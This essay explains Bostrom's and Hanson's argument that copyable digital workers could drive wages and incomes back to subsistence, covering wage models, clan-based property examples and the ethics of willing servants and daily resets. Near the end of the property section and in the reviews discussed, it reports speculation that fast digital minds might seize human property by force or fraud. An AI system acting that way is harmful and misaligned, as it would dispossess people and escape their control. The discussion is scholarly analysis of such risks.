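# Bostrom's Malthusian argument: copyable digital workers and the return of subsistence incomes

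## Malthus and Hanson: the argument before 2014

In chapter 11 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if machine intelligence arrived and no single power took charge of the world. He argued that digital workers, meaning minds or AI systems that do paid work and whose owners can copy them like other software, could push wages below what a human needs to live on. Unchecked copying could then return most minds to subsistence, the condition of most people before modern economic growth.

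In 1798 Thomas Malthus described the population mechanism that Bostrom's argument relies on, and in 1994 the economist Robin Hanson applied it to copyable minds.

The argument assumes a multipolar outcome, in which several powers compete and, in the words of the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17*, "no single agent takes over the world". The opposite is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a world government, an AI or an enforced set of rules. It could cap the number of minds everywhere at once, but when powers compete, a country that forbids copying may lose business to one that allows it.

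A digital mind is any mind that runs as software. Hanson wrote about one kind, the emulation, which he later called an "em". It is made by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of it on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires an emulation to reproduce the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, as well as its behaviour. A language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the diarist well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, so the report classes it as a simulation. Human emulation is a long way off. Researchers have complete wiring maps of adult fruit-fly brains, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, spike by spike. Most of the economics below would apply equally to an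 AI built from scratch, provided it could do a human's job and cost little to copy.

### Malthus's mechanism

Subsistence income is just enough to keep a worker alive and produce a replacement. A human couple needs enough to raise two children to adulthood, while a digital worker needs enough to pay for the hardware and energy it runs on.

Malthus held that human incomes fall back to subsistence whenever they rise above it. If a new crop makes everyone better off, parents have more children and fewer of the children die. A generation later, more workers share the same land, and because the best fields are already full, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Income per head falls until the average couple again raises only two surviving children. The population is then larger than it was before the new crop, but no richer. Economists call this state a Malthusian condition.

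Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, write the wage in such an economy as

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where Z is the fixed stock of land, L the number of workers, A productivity, and α a measure of how much land matters to production. The right-hand side is the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of work, and it sets the wage when employers compete. Take α as 0.5, a round number for illustration. Doubling the workforce then cuts the wage by about 29 per cent, and productivity has to rise by about 41 per cent to bring it back.

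England followed this curve for centuries. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 the economy was back almost exactly where it had been in 1300. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Over the same period, steam power made land less important to production, which weakened the link between more workers and lower wages.

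Even at its strongest, the Malthusian mechanism was slow. A doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its loss. Wages could therefore stay well above subsistence for generations. Once output began growing at modern rates, births never caught up with it.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, doubted that this escape was permanent. He argued that evolution favours whoever has the most surviving descendants in the long run, so a taste for small families should eventually die out. His example was the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that had averaged nine children per family for a century. Bostrom (2009) used the same group to argue that if social and economic conditions stayed as they are, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated." With nine surviving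 children per couple, a population multiplies four and a half times per generation, or grows about 5 per cent a year if a generation lasts thirty years. That is slightly faster than the 4.3 per cent that Hanson elsewhere treats as normal growth for the world economy, so the escape has depended partly on people wanting few children, as well as on fast growth. But human evolution is slow, and Hanson thought that if economic growth kept accelerating, it would soon exceed the fastest rate at which people could have babies.

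### What copying changes

A child takes two decades to raise and train, whereas a new copy of a skilled em can start work immediately. The em population could therefore grow as fast as factories could make computers to run it, provided someone paid for them. Hanson made the same point more generally in *AI is Acceleration*, published on Overcoming Bias in February 2026. He argued that over the last thousand years humanity has greatly sped up the growth of wealth but hardly sped up the growth of population, and that incomes should return to subsistence once some technology greatly speeds up population growth.

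His 1994 paper considers an em who works as a contract lawyer and is indifferent to whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy will start with nothing. She agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's wage, plus interest on any starting money, covers some minimum standard of living. When wages are comfortably above her minimum, the copy needs no starting money. A lender can lend the money for the new hardware, and the copy can repay it and still be glad to exist.

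The lawyer will keep agreeing to be copied until the wage drops to her minimum. Most other ems might refuse such offers, but this would make surprisingly little difference. Hanson's argument requires only that there be too many willing copiers for them to band together and hold their wages up. Contract lawyers' pay then falls to roughly the lowest wage any of these copiers will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of contract lawyers has grown, and copies of one person now make up a large fraction of the profession. A handful of unusual people can therefore drive wages down, whereas in Malthus's account the fertility of ordinary families does so.

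Hanson listed several things that would slow the fall in wages. Early ems would lack good bodies, so janitors should be safe for longer than programmers. A family of near-identical copies might do badly at work that rewards variety of thought. In trades where no em was trained, someone would have to lend a copy the money to learn, and would do so only if the wage exceeded the em's minimum by enough to cover the cost of learning.

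Hanson expected selection to favor ems who would work for very little. He accepted that hardly anyone today who would make a productive em would copy themselves to work for subsistence pay. If values stayed fixed, wages would stop falling once no capable em thought another copy worth making. But he expected values to change. Lenders would seek out capable candidates who would work for the least, since those candidates could best repay their loans. People who value life even when it is hard would multiply, and everyone else would become a shrinking share of the population. This selection would be fast because copies inherit an outlook far more exactly than children do.

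On this account, wages keep falling until a lower standard of living would reduce an em's productivity so much that it could no longer afford even that standard. Ems who copied themselves recklessly would waste their money and lose out in the long run. Selection would favour lineages that earned the best long-term return on everything they bought, including new skills and leisure, and spending that did not pay for itself would disappear. Selection would also favour a relaxed view of death, and an em might come to regard the end of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

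The lawyer's decision is ordinary economics if we assume the technology exists. The selection of values is much more speculative, because it assumes that lenders are free to pick whom they like and that the first people to become ems include someone suitable. Without this selection, wages would still fall a long way, but they might settle above subsistence.

### Richer owners, poorer workers

Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, because more workers would produce more. If ems had borrowed to buy their hardware, much of their pay would go to their lenders, and a human who held shares in those firms could lose a salary and still end up richer. Hanson said that the law would have to permit such loans and that ordinary people would have to own a broad range of assets beforehand. He advised people to diversify through mutual funds and property, and perhaps by selling a fraction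 of their future wages, and to save more if they couldn't diversify.

Hanson also expected a political backlash, but thought prohibition would fail. Without a world government or strong agreements between states, some country would go ahead, and covert copying might persist even under a world government. Delay would also make the eventual transition more sudden, because computers would be cheaper by then, and would give the first few ems a larger head start. If voters insisted on action, he preferred that politicians tax ems and their copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. In a footnote he conceded that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also warned that very heavy taxes might be unwise, because excluded groups are more likely to revolt.

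### A rule for the wage

Hanson later condensed the wage argument into a rule, which he gave in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* while he was writing his book *The Age of Em*. When factories can make em computers quickly, the wage for a job falls to the sum of

- the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em;
- the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies;
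- whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work.

Suppose, for illustration, that an em costs $1,000 a year to run and that training a first-rate lawyer costs $10 million. Spread over a million copies, the training costs $10 per copy. If each copy earns that back in one year, the wage is about $1,010 plus the premium. With only a hundred copies, the training costs $100,000 per copy and the wage is about $101,000 plus the premium. A low wage therefore depends on many copies sharing the cost of training, as well as on cheap computers.

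Skilled people earn more today partly because they are scarce, and copying them would end that scarcity. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson predicted that most of the usual premium for being smarter or healthier would vanish, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib that year. Employers who now limit how many lawyers they hire because lawyers are expensive would hire more of them and fewer janitors.

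### First a complement, then a substitute

Machines have mostly raised wages, which is the obvious objection to this argument. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson built a growth model in which the same assumptions produce both that rise and a later collapse in wages.

The economy can be treated as a list of jobs, each of which a human or a computer can do. Doing one job better makes all the other jobs more valuable, so a computer that takes over the bookkeeping raises the value of the human sales staff. But within any one job, the computer replaces the person. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and most humans gain. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, and humans move to the jobs where their own advantage is greatest. When few such jobs remain, the effect of being replaced can outweigh the increased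 value of the work humans still do.

The simplest version of the model shows what happens to pay. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, and L is labour. Labour is itself a sum, L = H + U, of human workers H and machines U that can do anything a human can. At first such machines cost too much and U is zero. The wage is then αY/H, which rises with output per person, as it has in recent history. Once it pays to build the machines, investors add them until a machine worker earns no more than an ordinary computer of the same price. From then on

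wage = (I + d) × P

where P is the price of the machine, I the interest rate, and d the rate at which computer prices are falling. The owner has to recover the interest on the purchase and also the value the machine loses as cheaper ones appear. A human who does the same work gets the same wage.

Suppose a machine worker costs $20,000, interest is 5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years. The wage is then about $7,900 a year, and half that two years later. If prices stopped falling, the wage would settle at the interest alone, $1,000 a year for a $20,000 machine. The formula does not include human subsistence, and Hanson noted that wages might well fall below that level if machine subsistence were lower.

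With parameters that Hanson called conservative, annual growth in total output rises from 4.3 per cent to 45 per cent, and the world economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The number of machine workers grows even faster, so consumption per mind falls.

Human wages do not always collapse in the model. Some buyers may want a service because a human performs it, for the status of having a real person wait on them. If such work keeps even a fifth of labour's original share of output, the economy still doubles every 27 months and human wages rise along with it. The prediction of collapsing wages therefore depends on an assumption about the tastes of the people who own the capital, which does not follow from economics alone.

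### Whose income falls

In May 2011 Hanson and Caplan discussed the question and found that they nearly agreed. According to Caplan's account on Econlib (2011), wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, because machines would be cheap and almost perfect substitutes for people. Human consumption would stay far higher because humans would own land, capital and "vast numbers of robots", while machines would have only their wages. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, the economist who argued that population growth brings plenty. He added that if the machines had no mental states, their low pay would cause no hardship.

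The writer Matt Yglesias, whom Caplan quoted in a follow-up on Econlib, disagreed with how the slogan divided winners from losers. He saw plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which he identified as Karl Marx's forecast, and he favoured Marx's remedy of socialism. His economic reading fits Hanson's model better than the slogan does, because humans in the model prosper only if they keep their share of the capital, and a human who owns nothing earns a machine's wage. Hanson told io9 that most humans would need assets other than their ability to work to survive, and that those without any "may or may not get charity from other humans".

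## Bostrom's argument in 2014, from wages to population

Bostrom started from Hanson's economy of copied workers and asked what would happen to the humans in it. He assumed that governments regulate little, the law protects property strongly, and cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly. He explained in a note that he chose this case because it is the easiest to analyze with standard economics, and that it was not necessarily the most likely or the best. His argument therefore does not cover a world where every copy needs a license.

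### Step 1: Wages fall to the cost of a machine

If machine workers become cheaper and more capable than people in nearly every job, with robot bodies for the physical ones, human pay falls to the cost of the machine, as in Hanson's model. That may be far too little to live on, and retraining doesn't help because the machines are better at the other jobs too.

Bostrom too made an exception for work that customers want a human to do, such as handmade goods, sport and art. A concert audience might want to know that the pianist is really hearing the music. But engineers might build a machine pianist with the same experiences. Human pianists would then depend on customers who object to machines as such, perhaps on religious grounds, as some Jews and Muslims refuse food prepared in forbidden ways. Bostrom did not guess how many such customers there would be.

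Machines have so far raised average wages, but Bostrom used the example of horses to show how that can reverse. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. By Bostrom's figures, the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Many of the surplus animals went to meatpackers for dog food and glue. The number then recovered to just under 10 million because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure. New trillionaires might likewise pay well for human services they don't strictly need.

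Bostrom's horse figures are rougher than they look. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives 26.5 million for 1915, but that includes mules. It gives 7.6 million for 1950, 4.3 million for 1955 and 3.1 million for 1960, so the population did collapse, but more slowly than Bostrom's dates imply. The recovery is harder to measure. Bostrom's source, a survey for the American Horse Council, the industry's lobby, estimated 9.2 million horses in 2003. The Department of Agriculture found 3.75 million equines in 2002, but counted only those on working farms. The council's newer *Economic impact study* (2023) gives 6.65 million horses. If the council's two surveys are comparable, the number of horses has fallen by more than a quarter since 2003.

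Bostrom admitted that the parallel is inexact. Horses have been better off than humans might be in one respect, because nobody has built a complete substitute for a horse. If someone sold a cheap mechanical animal that ate hay and looked, smelled and behaved like a real one, demand for real horses would probably fall further. But humans, unlike horses, own capital and can organise politically.

### Step 2: Income moves to the owners of capital

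For a long time about 30 per cent of world income has gone to the owners of capital and about 70 per cent to workers. If AI counts as capital and does all the work, the capital share rises to nearly 100 per cent. World output also grows enormously. If it rises from 100 to 1,000, for example, wages fall from 70 to almost nothing, while income from capital rises from 30 to almost 1,000. Humanity is then about ten times richer while earning almost no wages, provided that humans own the machines.

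How much each person gets depends on what they owned beforehand. Even a small holding could grow into a fortune, but many people have none. Bostrom cited Denmark and Sweden, where 30 per cent of the population report negative wealth, many of them young middle-class people with student loans. Members of a funded pension scheme should do well, because the scheme owns assets. Many European state pensions own very little and pay pensioners out of current wages, so their revenue would disappear along with the wages, and governments would have to find the money elsewhere.

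Bostrom thought they could find it, by taxing profits or selling public land. His sum goes as follows. A pension of $90,000 a year for each of 7 billion people costs $630 trillion, which was ten times world output when he wrote. World output grew about nineteenfold during the twentieth century. Two more centuries at that rate would multiply it by 19 × 19, or 361, and the pension would then cost

10 / 361 ≈ 2.8 per cent of world output.

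Bostrom rounded this to 3 per cent and added that an intelligence explosion, a rapid runaway improvement in AI, might compress the two centuries of growth into much less time.

He also wrote that a single country could pay for everyone on Earth at no greater proportional cost than many countries' foreign aid. The calculation doesn't support this. The United Nations' target for aid is 0.7 per cent of national income, and world output would have to be about four times larger than in the calculation to bring the cost down to that level, even if all countries split it. That may be a minor correction given the scale of growth he had in mind. The calculation depends much more on the number of pensioners staying at 7 billion.

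### Step 3: The human population catches up

Machines that substitute for people would push human wages down even if the number of humans never changed, though people who owned shares or drew a good pension could still live very well. Bostrom's next claim is about income per head, and it applies to owners too. If the population grows faster than the economy, average income falls, whether it comes from wages, dividends or pensions. Readers often merge these two claims, but either could be true without the other. Human labour could become worthless in a world with a small, rich population, and population growth could return a world to poverty even without intelligent machines.

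Bostrom drew an uncomfortable conclusion from Malthus, that for most of history plague, war and inequality were among the few things that lifted anyone above subsistence. Inequality did so by letting a small elite live well, though the population was somewhat smaller as a result.

Bostrom agreed with Hanson that today's low birth rates are probably temporary. In the environment where humans evolved, a healthy sex drive was enough to produce many children. Contraception has broken that link, and few people now take even easy opportunities to have more descendants, such as donating sperm or eggs. Selection should therefore favour people who directly want many children. Cultural change may raise birth rates before genetic change does, through groups such as the Hutterites or the Quiverfull movement, a network of evangelical Christians who welcome as many children as possible. A government could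 limit births, but it would have to keep tightening the limits, because the people who most wanted to evade them would leave the most descendants.

The human population has grown about a thousandfold in 9,000 years. If it doubled every thirty-year generation, which Bostrom thought people could easily do if they wanted to, it would grow a thousandfold in 300 years. Over the two centuries covered by the pension calculation, it would grow about a hundredfold, and paying each person the same $90,000 would cost nearly three times world output.

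Settling space would only postpone the problem. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 17*, one reader suggested that humans could spread through the universe fast enough to outpace population growth. Another replied that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. Between the thousandth and two-thousandth years of expansion, the volume would grow at most eightfold, while a population that doubled every thirty years would grow about ten billion times.

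In the extreme case, Bostrom expected most humans to be idle and live on income from tiny investments. He used a small calculation to show why they might not work. Suppose an idle person needs $1 a day to live, and competition from machines holds the wage at 1 cent an hour. If working required no extra food, the population should grow until capital paid each person only 90 cents a day, with ten hours of labour supplying the other 10 cents. But if each hour of work adds 2 cents to the food bill, a worker loses a cent an hour and is better off idle. Bostrom imagined these people taking drugs to stunt their growth and slow their metabolism, and perhaps ending up as brains in vats, saving to pay for a clone.

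The selection argument is sound under its assumptions, but it requires many generations in which nothing else changes. Bostrom acknowledged this by assuming unchanging technology and continued prosperity. For biological humans, the predicted effect would take at least centuries.

### Step 4: Copying removes the delay

Bostrom wrote that a population of emulations or AIs could double in minutes and would soon use up all the available hardware. If it doubled every ten minutes, one mind would become about a million in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

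That pace can't last, because it only fills computers that already exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a later paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes the same condition, describing exact copying as quick and easy "provided computer hardware is available". Population growth then slows to the pace at which factories add computers or programmers make minds cheaper to run. Digital minds would therefore reach subsistence almost at once and stay there while their numbers grew along with the economy.

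This does not necessarily make a human shareholder poor. A billion new minds that own nothing have no claim on anyone's dividends, and their work may increase those dividends. Whether poverty spreads from the copies to everyone else depends on how ownership is distributed.

### Step 5: Property protects those who limit their numbers

Bostrom explored this with a simple model in which the world consists of clans, closed groups that each set their own policy on saving and reproduction. Some clans spend their inheritance, and their members must then live by their labour or die. Others invest but reproduce without limit, until their members are so poor that they die almost as fast as they multiply. A third kind lets its numbers grow more slowly than its capital, so its members get richer.

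He gave no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Two clans each start with one member and 1,000 units of capital, which grows by 50 per cent a year. One clan doubles its membership every year. The other adds 20 per cent. After ten years:

| | Members | Capital | Capital per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clan that doubles every year | 1,024 | 57,665 | 56 |
| Clan that adds 20 per cent a year | about 6 | 57,665 | about 9,300 |
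| Both clans, if they pool everything | about 1,030 | 115,330 | 112 |

Both clans had the same opportunities and own the same total capital. In the fast-growing clan, capital per member falls by a quarter every year, because capital grows by half while membership doubles. If a mind needs 20 units to support itself, the clan falls to that level during its fourteenth year. After that, its membership can grow no faster than its capital. In the slow-growing clan, capital per member rises by 25 per cent a year as long as returns don't fall.

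Strong property rights can therefore keep a Malthusian condition from becoming universal, but not from becoming very common. In the example, more than 99 per cent of the minds belong to the clan that is sinking toward subsistence. Selection would also continue among the prudent clans, and those that saved most would come to own most of the economy. Bostrom pictured them as misers who live like beggars despite their vast fortunes. They would start to spend only when they ran out of things to invest in, which he thought might take billions of years.

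### Step 6: Sharing spreads the poverty

Suppose the two clans pool their wealth, perhaps because the poor clan's members never asked to exist and it seems cruel to let them starve. Each member then has 112 units, which is double what the poor had and almost 99 per cent less than the rich had. There is no longer a rich clan to help, so if copying continues at the old rate, the average falls back to 56 in less than two and a half years.

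Pooling also reduces how much property a mind gives up when it copies itself. A member with 112 units that funds a copy from its own property is left with 56 after an equal split. If the copy draws on the common pool instead, everyone's share, including the parent's, drops by about a tenth of a unit. Those who copy most therefore gain a growing share of the pool and leave less for the others. Bostrom wrote that such redistribution, carried to the limit, would leave every member of every clan equally poor, at subsistence level.

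Copying complicates the obvious remedy for the loss of wages in Step 1, which is to share wealth. Sharing works well for a fixed number of humans. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at eighteen, so that people have capital as well as labour. If each new copy of a digital mind also qualified, the scheme would pay people to make copies. According to the *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, an equal basic income for humans and digital minds would fall below human subsistence once there were enough digital minds.

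If parents provide for their offspring from their own resources, the poverty is confined to the clan that causes it, so the reading-group notes are only partly right that the world can avoid this outcome that way. In the table, the fast-growing clan paid for its own members and still ended up with 56 units each. Protecting the copies themselves would take a stricter rule, such as a minimum endowment for every new mind. If each had to start with 1,000 units, the fast-growing clan could add at most 50 per cent a year. But such a rule would be regulation, which Bostrom's opening assumptions mostly exclude, and someone would have to enforce it on every clan.

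One commenter in the reading group noted that many people want to give capital to anyone who has none, but also dislike the prospect of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. With free copying, giving capital to everyone who lacks it tends to produce such a population.

### Step 7: The protection lasts only as long as the rights

Even with secure property, humans' share of wealth might slowly shrink. Brilliant investors can earn more than the market rate, and machines would be better investors than people. Suppose humans begin with 90 per cent of all wealth and earn 30 per cent a year, while machines begin with 10 per cent and earn 50. After twenty years humans own about a third of the total, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero, yet their wealth has grown 190-fold. Bostrom called this modestly good news. He added that humans would earn the same return as machines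 if they had completely solved the control problem, which is how to get a powerful AI to do what its owners intend, because machines could then manage their savings.

All of this assumes that the machines respect human property. If they found ways to take it by force or fraud, human owners would have to spend their capital before they lost it, or spend much of it on security. Digital minds might also act too quickly for humans to respond.

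Bostrom credited Shulman with a calculation that makes the danger concrete. If digital society runs a thousand times faster than ours, a person who expects to live another fifty years is relying on it to respect human property through 50,000 years of its own politics. No human state has come close to lasting that long. Even if the risk of a catastrophic upheaval were only 0.01 per cent in each of those years, the chance of getting through all of them would be

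0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.7 per cent.

For even odds, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 72,000.

The calculation probably overstates the danger somewhat, because it assumes that every risk speeds up along with thought. Armies, power stations and chip factories still move at physical speed, so a revolution that needs them can't happen a thousand times faster. Elections, new ideologies and changes in the law could happen that much faster, and a change in the law can abolish a property right. Bostrom suggested a more stable digital order as a way out, perhaps a singleton that made itself steadily more stable. In that case, human owners might be able to keep their property only if the multipolar world ended.

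## How the digital workers would live: Bostrom's worries and the replies

In Bostrom's scenario, poor, idle humans would live among inventions they couldn't afford, such as anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality. They could cut their living costs by becoming emulations, because the best hardware would run a mind more cheaply than a brain does. But if governments paid pensions only to biological humans, many people would have a reason to keep their bodies.

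In *Superintelligence 18*, the notes for a 2015 session of the reading group, the organiser doubted that humans would be poor. People with some investments should do well unless they lost these to theft or sharp dealing, or the number of people grew enormously, and the organiser thought these risks fairly small. In a June 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, Caplan wrote that humans in Hanson's scenario would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". Like Shulman, he then questioned how long that could last when ems live so much faster than humans. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be about 40 per cent. Caplan didn't expect this, because he thought people would copy only docile ems.

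If the digital workers are conscious, they probably have moral status, which means that they matter for their own sake. They could also vastly outnumber humans, so Bostrom thought their welfare might be the most important aspect of the outcome.

### Slaves and subsistence workers

Bostrom doubted it would matter much whether digital workers were slaves or employees. An employee on a subsistence wage would spend all of it on hardware and energy, and a slave's owner would pay for the same things. In both cases, the worker would have nothing left over.

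A minimum wage might not keep digital workers above subsistence. Suppose a worker costs $1,000 a year to run and the law sets the wage at $2,000. An investor who finds workers willing to hand back the extra $1,000 can undercut everyone else and then copy those workers. Bostrom called the result voluntary slavery. He thought investors could achieve much of this just by choosing among existing human characters, and could modify the code if that wasn't enough.

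One commenter in the reading group found the donations fanciful, because a worker near subsistence has little to donate. Another, apparently Hanson (a reply opens "Hi Robin"), objected that "having a low wage is just not like being a slave", since most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves. He said a poor em would work long hours but needn't feel hunger, cold or illness, and its virtual surroundings could look luxurious. Someone replied that ems who cared about luxury would lose out to ems who thought only about their jobs.

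Bostrom's comparison covers only what the worker consumes. An employee can also resign, which limits what an employer can do to her. Hanson had argued that pain must be a poor motivator for advanced work because employers so rarely use it today. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that fear of execution strongly motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. If Caplan is right, legal freedom could matter a great deal to an em, even one with the same income as a slave. In a response on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had never claimed that ems would not be slaves. He saw no good reason to expect that most would be, since most people in history weren't, even when competition was strong.

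The right to resign helps only a worker who might want to use it. Caplan expected employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Hanson often predicts what ems would do from what typical humans do, and those predictions become unreliable if nearly all ems descend from a few very untypical people. This is a serious objection to Hanson's detailed predictions, and it makes Bostrom's voluntary slaves more plausible. Volunteers may not be hard to find. A commenter in the reading group pointed out that some people wouldn't identify with their copies, and would agree to copying with almost no assurances about how anyone treated the copy, which would have to live with the original's decision.

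### Is it wrong to create a willing servant?

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defended designing robots that want to serve people. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argued against it, using an example that avoids the usual complaints about slavery. The servants in the example are about as intelligent as humans and have moral status. They enjoy their work, can leave whenever they like and never have to do anything immoral. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence, so nobody has brainwashed them, and they want nothing else.

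Bales argues that making such a being impairs its autonomy, by which he broadly means its ability to govern its own actions and desires. The servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants, but even she would probably have some wishes of her own, whereas the servant has none. Bales also objects to where the servant's desire came from. Genes and parents shape human desires too, but people can outgrow many of them. The servant can't outgrow its desire because it has no other desire that might lead it to change.

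One defence is that the servant has lost nothing, since it wouldn't exist if nobody had wanted a servant, and it enjoys existing. Bales replies that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. A husband who switches his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom may do her no harm overall, but he still shouldn't do it. Bales also borrows a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery. That seems wrong even if the child's life is worth living.

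These examples show that the defence is incomplete. They are weaker evidence that a happy servant is a victim, because the wife and the child have wishes that somebody else overrides. Bales admitted that he might be projecting human needs onto AIs. He also assumed the disputed theory that autonomy depends partly on a person's relationships and history. He concluded that we have a strong reason not to create willing servants, though other reasons could outweigh it.

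The argument applies better to an AI designed from scratch than to an em. A copy of a humble workaholic would still have memories and tastes unrelated to work, and nobody would have installed her diligence. If investors edited out everything except the diligence, the em would be much closer to the servant Bales describes.

### Lives that last a day

Since a copied em needs no raising or training, an employer could start one whenever there was work and stop it when the work ran out. Bostrom thought many ems might experience only one day of life.

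Employers could also save money on rest. When an em got tired, they could erase it and start a copy saved that morning, when it was fresh. If an em normally works eight hours in every twenty-four, resets let the same computer do three times as much work. If enough ems accept this, competition pushes the wage for an hour's work down to roughly the cost of an hour's hardware, leaving aside the cost of training. An em that works for eight hours and spends sixteen sleeping and relaxing then earns only a third of the rent on its hardware.

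An em that is reset every day forgets that day, so it could never write a book. But Bostrom thought a trained shop assistant might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. Employers could train a few ems for years, with coaches and proper sleep, and use the best as templates for millions of copies a day. Each copy might wake up remembering that it had graduated top of its class, taken a holiday and just heard a rousing speech. It wouldn't worry much about its end that evening, because employers wouldn't have chosen a template that did. In sensitive jobs, frequent resets would also leave workers little time to plot against their employers.

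Hanson thought that long-lived workers would keep an advantage in many jobs. In a comment under Caplan's review on Econlib, he noted that workers over time learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. Daily resets would erase that knowledge, so they probably suit routine work best.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save an em at its most productive moment, run a copy for one short task, then delete that copy and start another. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The group might gain even more from experiments, such as trying different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keeping the best pupils and deleting the rest. It could test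 the software equivalent of brain surgery in the same way, though he expected most of those trials to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

Some members might accept deletion because they thought they would survive as another copy. Shulman cited a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying that the person dies. Other members might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might for her country. When wages are at subsistence, even a modest productivity advantage lets one group outbid another for hardware. Shulman therefore expected superorganisms to make up most of the em population in an unregulated market.

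A government might try to protect ems by banning deletion without consent. Bostrom pointed out that this would give superorganisms a particularly strong advantage. Firms that employed ems who wanted to live would have to pay for the upkeep of every obsolete worker indefinitely, while superorganisms could delete their obsolete members, who would consent. The ban could therefore make the ems it was meant to protect too expensive to employ.

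How bad this would be depends on whether a deleted em survives as its saved copy. If it does, it loses only a day's memories, which is close to Hanson's comparison with forgetting a party. If each copy is a separate person, a large customer-service firm would be ending millions of lives a day. The ems' own opinions wouldn't help us decide, because employers would select ems who believed they would survive deletion, whether or not that was true.

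### Mood as a business decision

Most humans describe themselves as fairly happy. Bostrom cited worldwide surveys in which people rated their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers asked how often people had recently felt good and bad emotions, the net score was about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1.

He thought we could learn little about ems from these figures. Ems might work much harder than we do, but they might also never be ill. More importantly, an owner could adjust an em's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery, so we can't work out how an em would feel by imagining ourselves in its job. Owners who wanted the highest return would choose whichever mood made their ems most productive.

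Nobody knows which mood that is. Moderate happiness seems to have helped our hunter-gatherer ancestors, which gives some reason for hope, but it might not help an em. Bostrom suggested that cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show other people that one was healthy and well liked, and an employer who can test an em thoroughly doesn't need that signal.

In Bostrom's bleak case, joyful workers waste energy on flights of fancy, while those who concentrate anxiously on avoiding mistakes get more done. He imagined running on a steep treadmill with more than 49 years to go until the next break, which will also be death. In his pleasant case, joyful eagerness is the best mood for most jobs. Ems never get hurt, and they work in mountain palaces or on beaches because virtual scenery takes few resources to create. Bostrom didn't say which case was more likely. Different jobs might also call for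 different moods, since worry might help a worker check invoices but ruin a researcher's work.

In a reply that *Superintelligence 18* reproduces at length, Hanson compared people who reject this future to parents who disown a child. He said such parents should first find out whether the child has betrayed one of their core values or only an opinion they happened to pick up. Foragers criticised the way farmers lived, and farmers criticised industrial society, so our own ancestors might have disowned us. Hanson advised people to learn what ems would enjoy and take pride in, and what they would dislike about us, before deciding. If someone still wanted to disown them after that, he couldn't confidently call that person wrong.

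This is good advice against hasty disgust, and Bostrom too warned readers not to project their own feelings onto ems. But an em's good opinion of its life would be weaker evidence than a farmer's, because investors would pick ems partly for not complaining, and nobody picked the first farmers that way. Some of those ems would be happy, but others might be miserable and uncomplaining, and investors would copy them just as readily if they worked better.

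Hanson also tried to reassure readers by pointing out that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replied that this would not comfort any middle-class parent whose own child faced such a life. People can live on very little, as they did in the past, but that doesn't mean we should be content to see such poverty return.

### From outsourced arithmetic to an empty Disneyland

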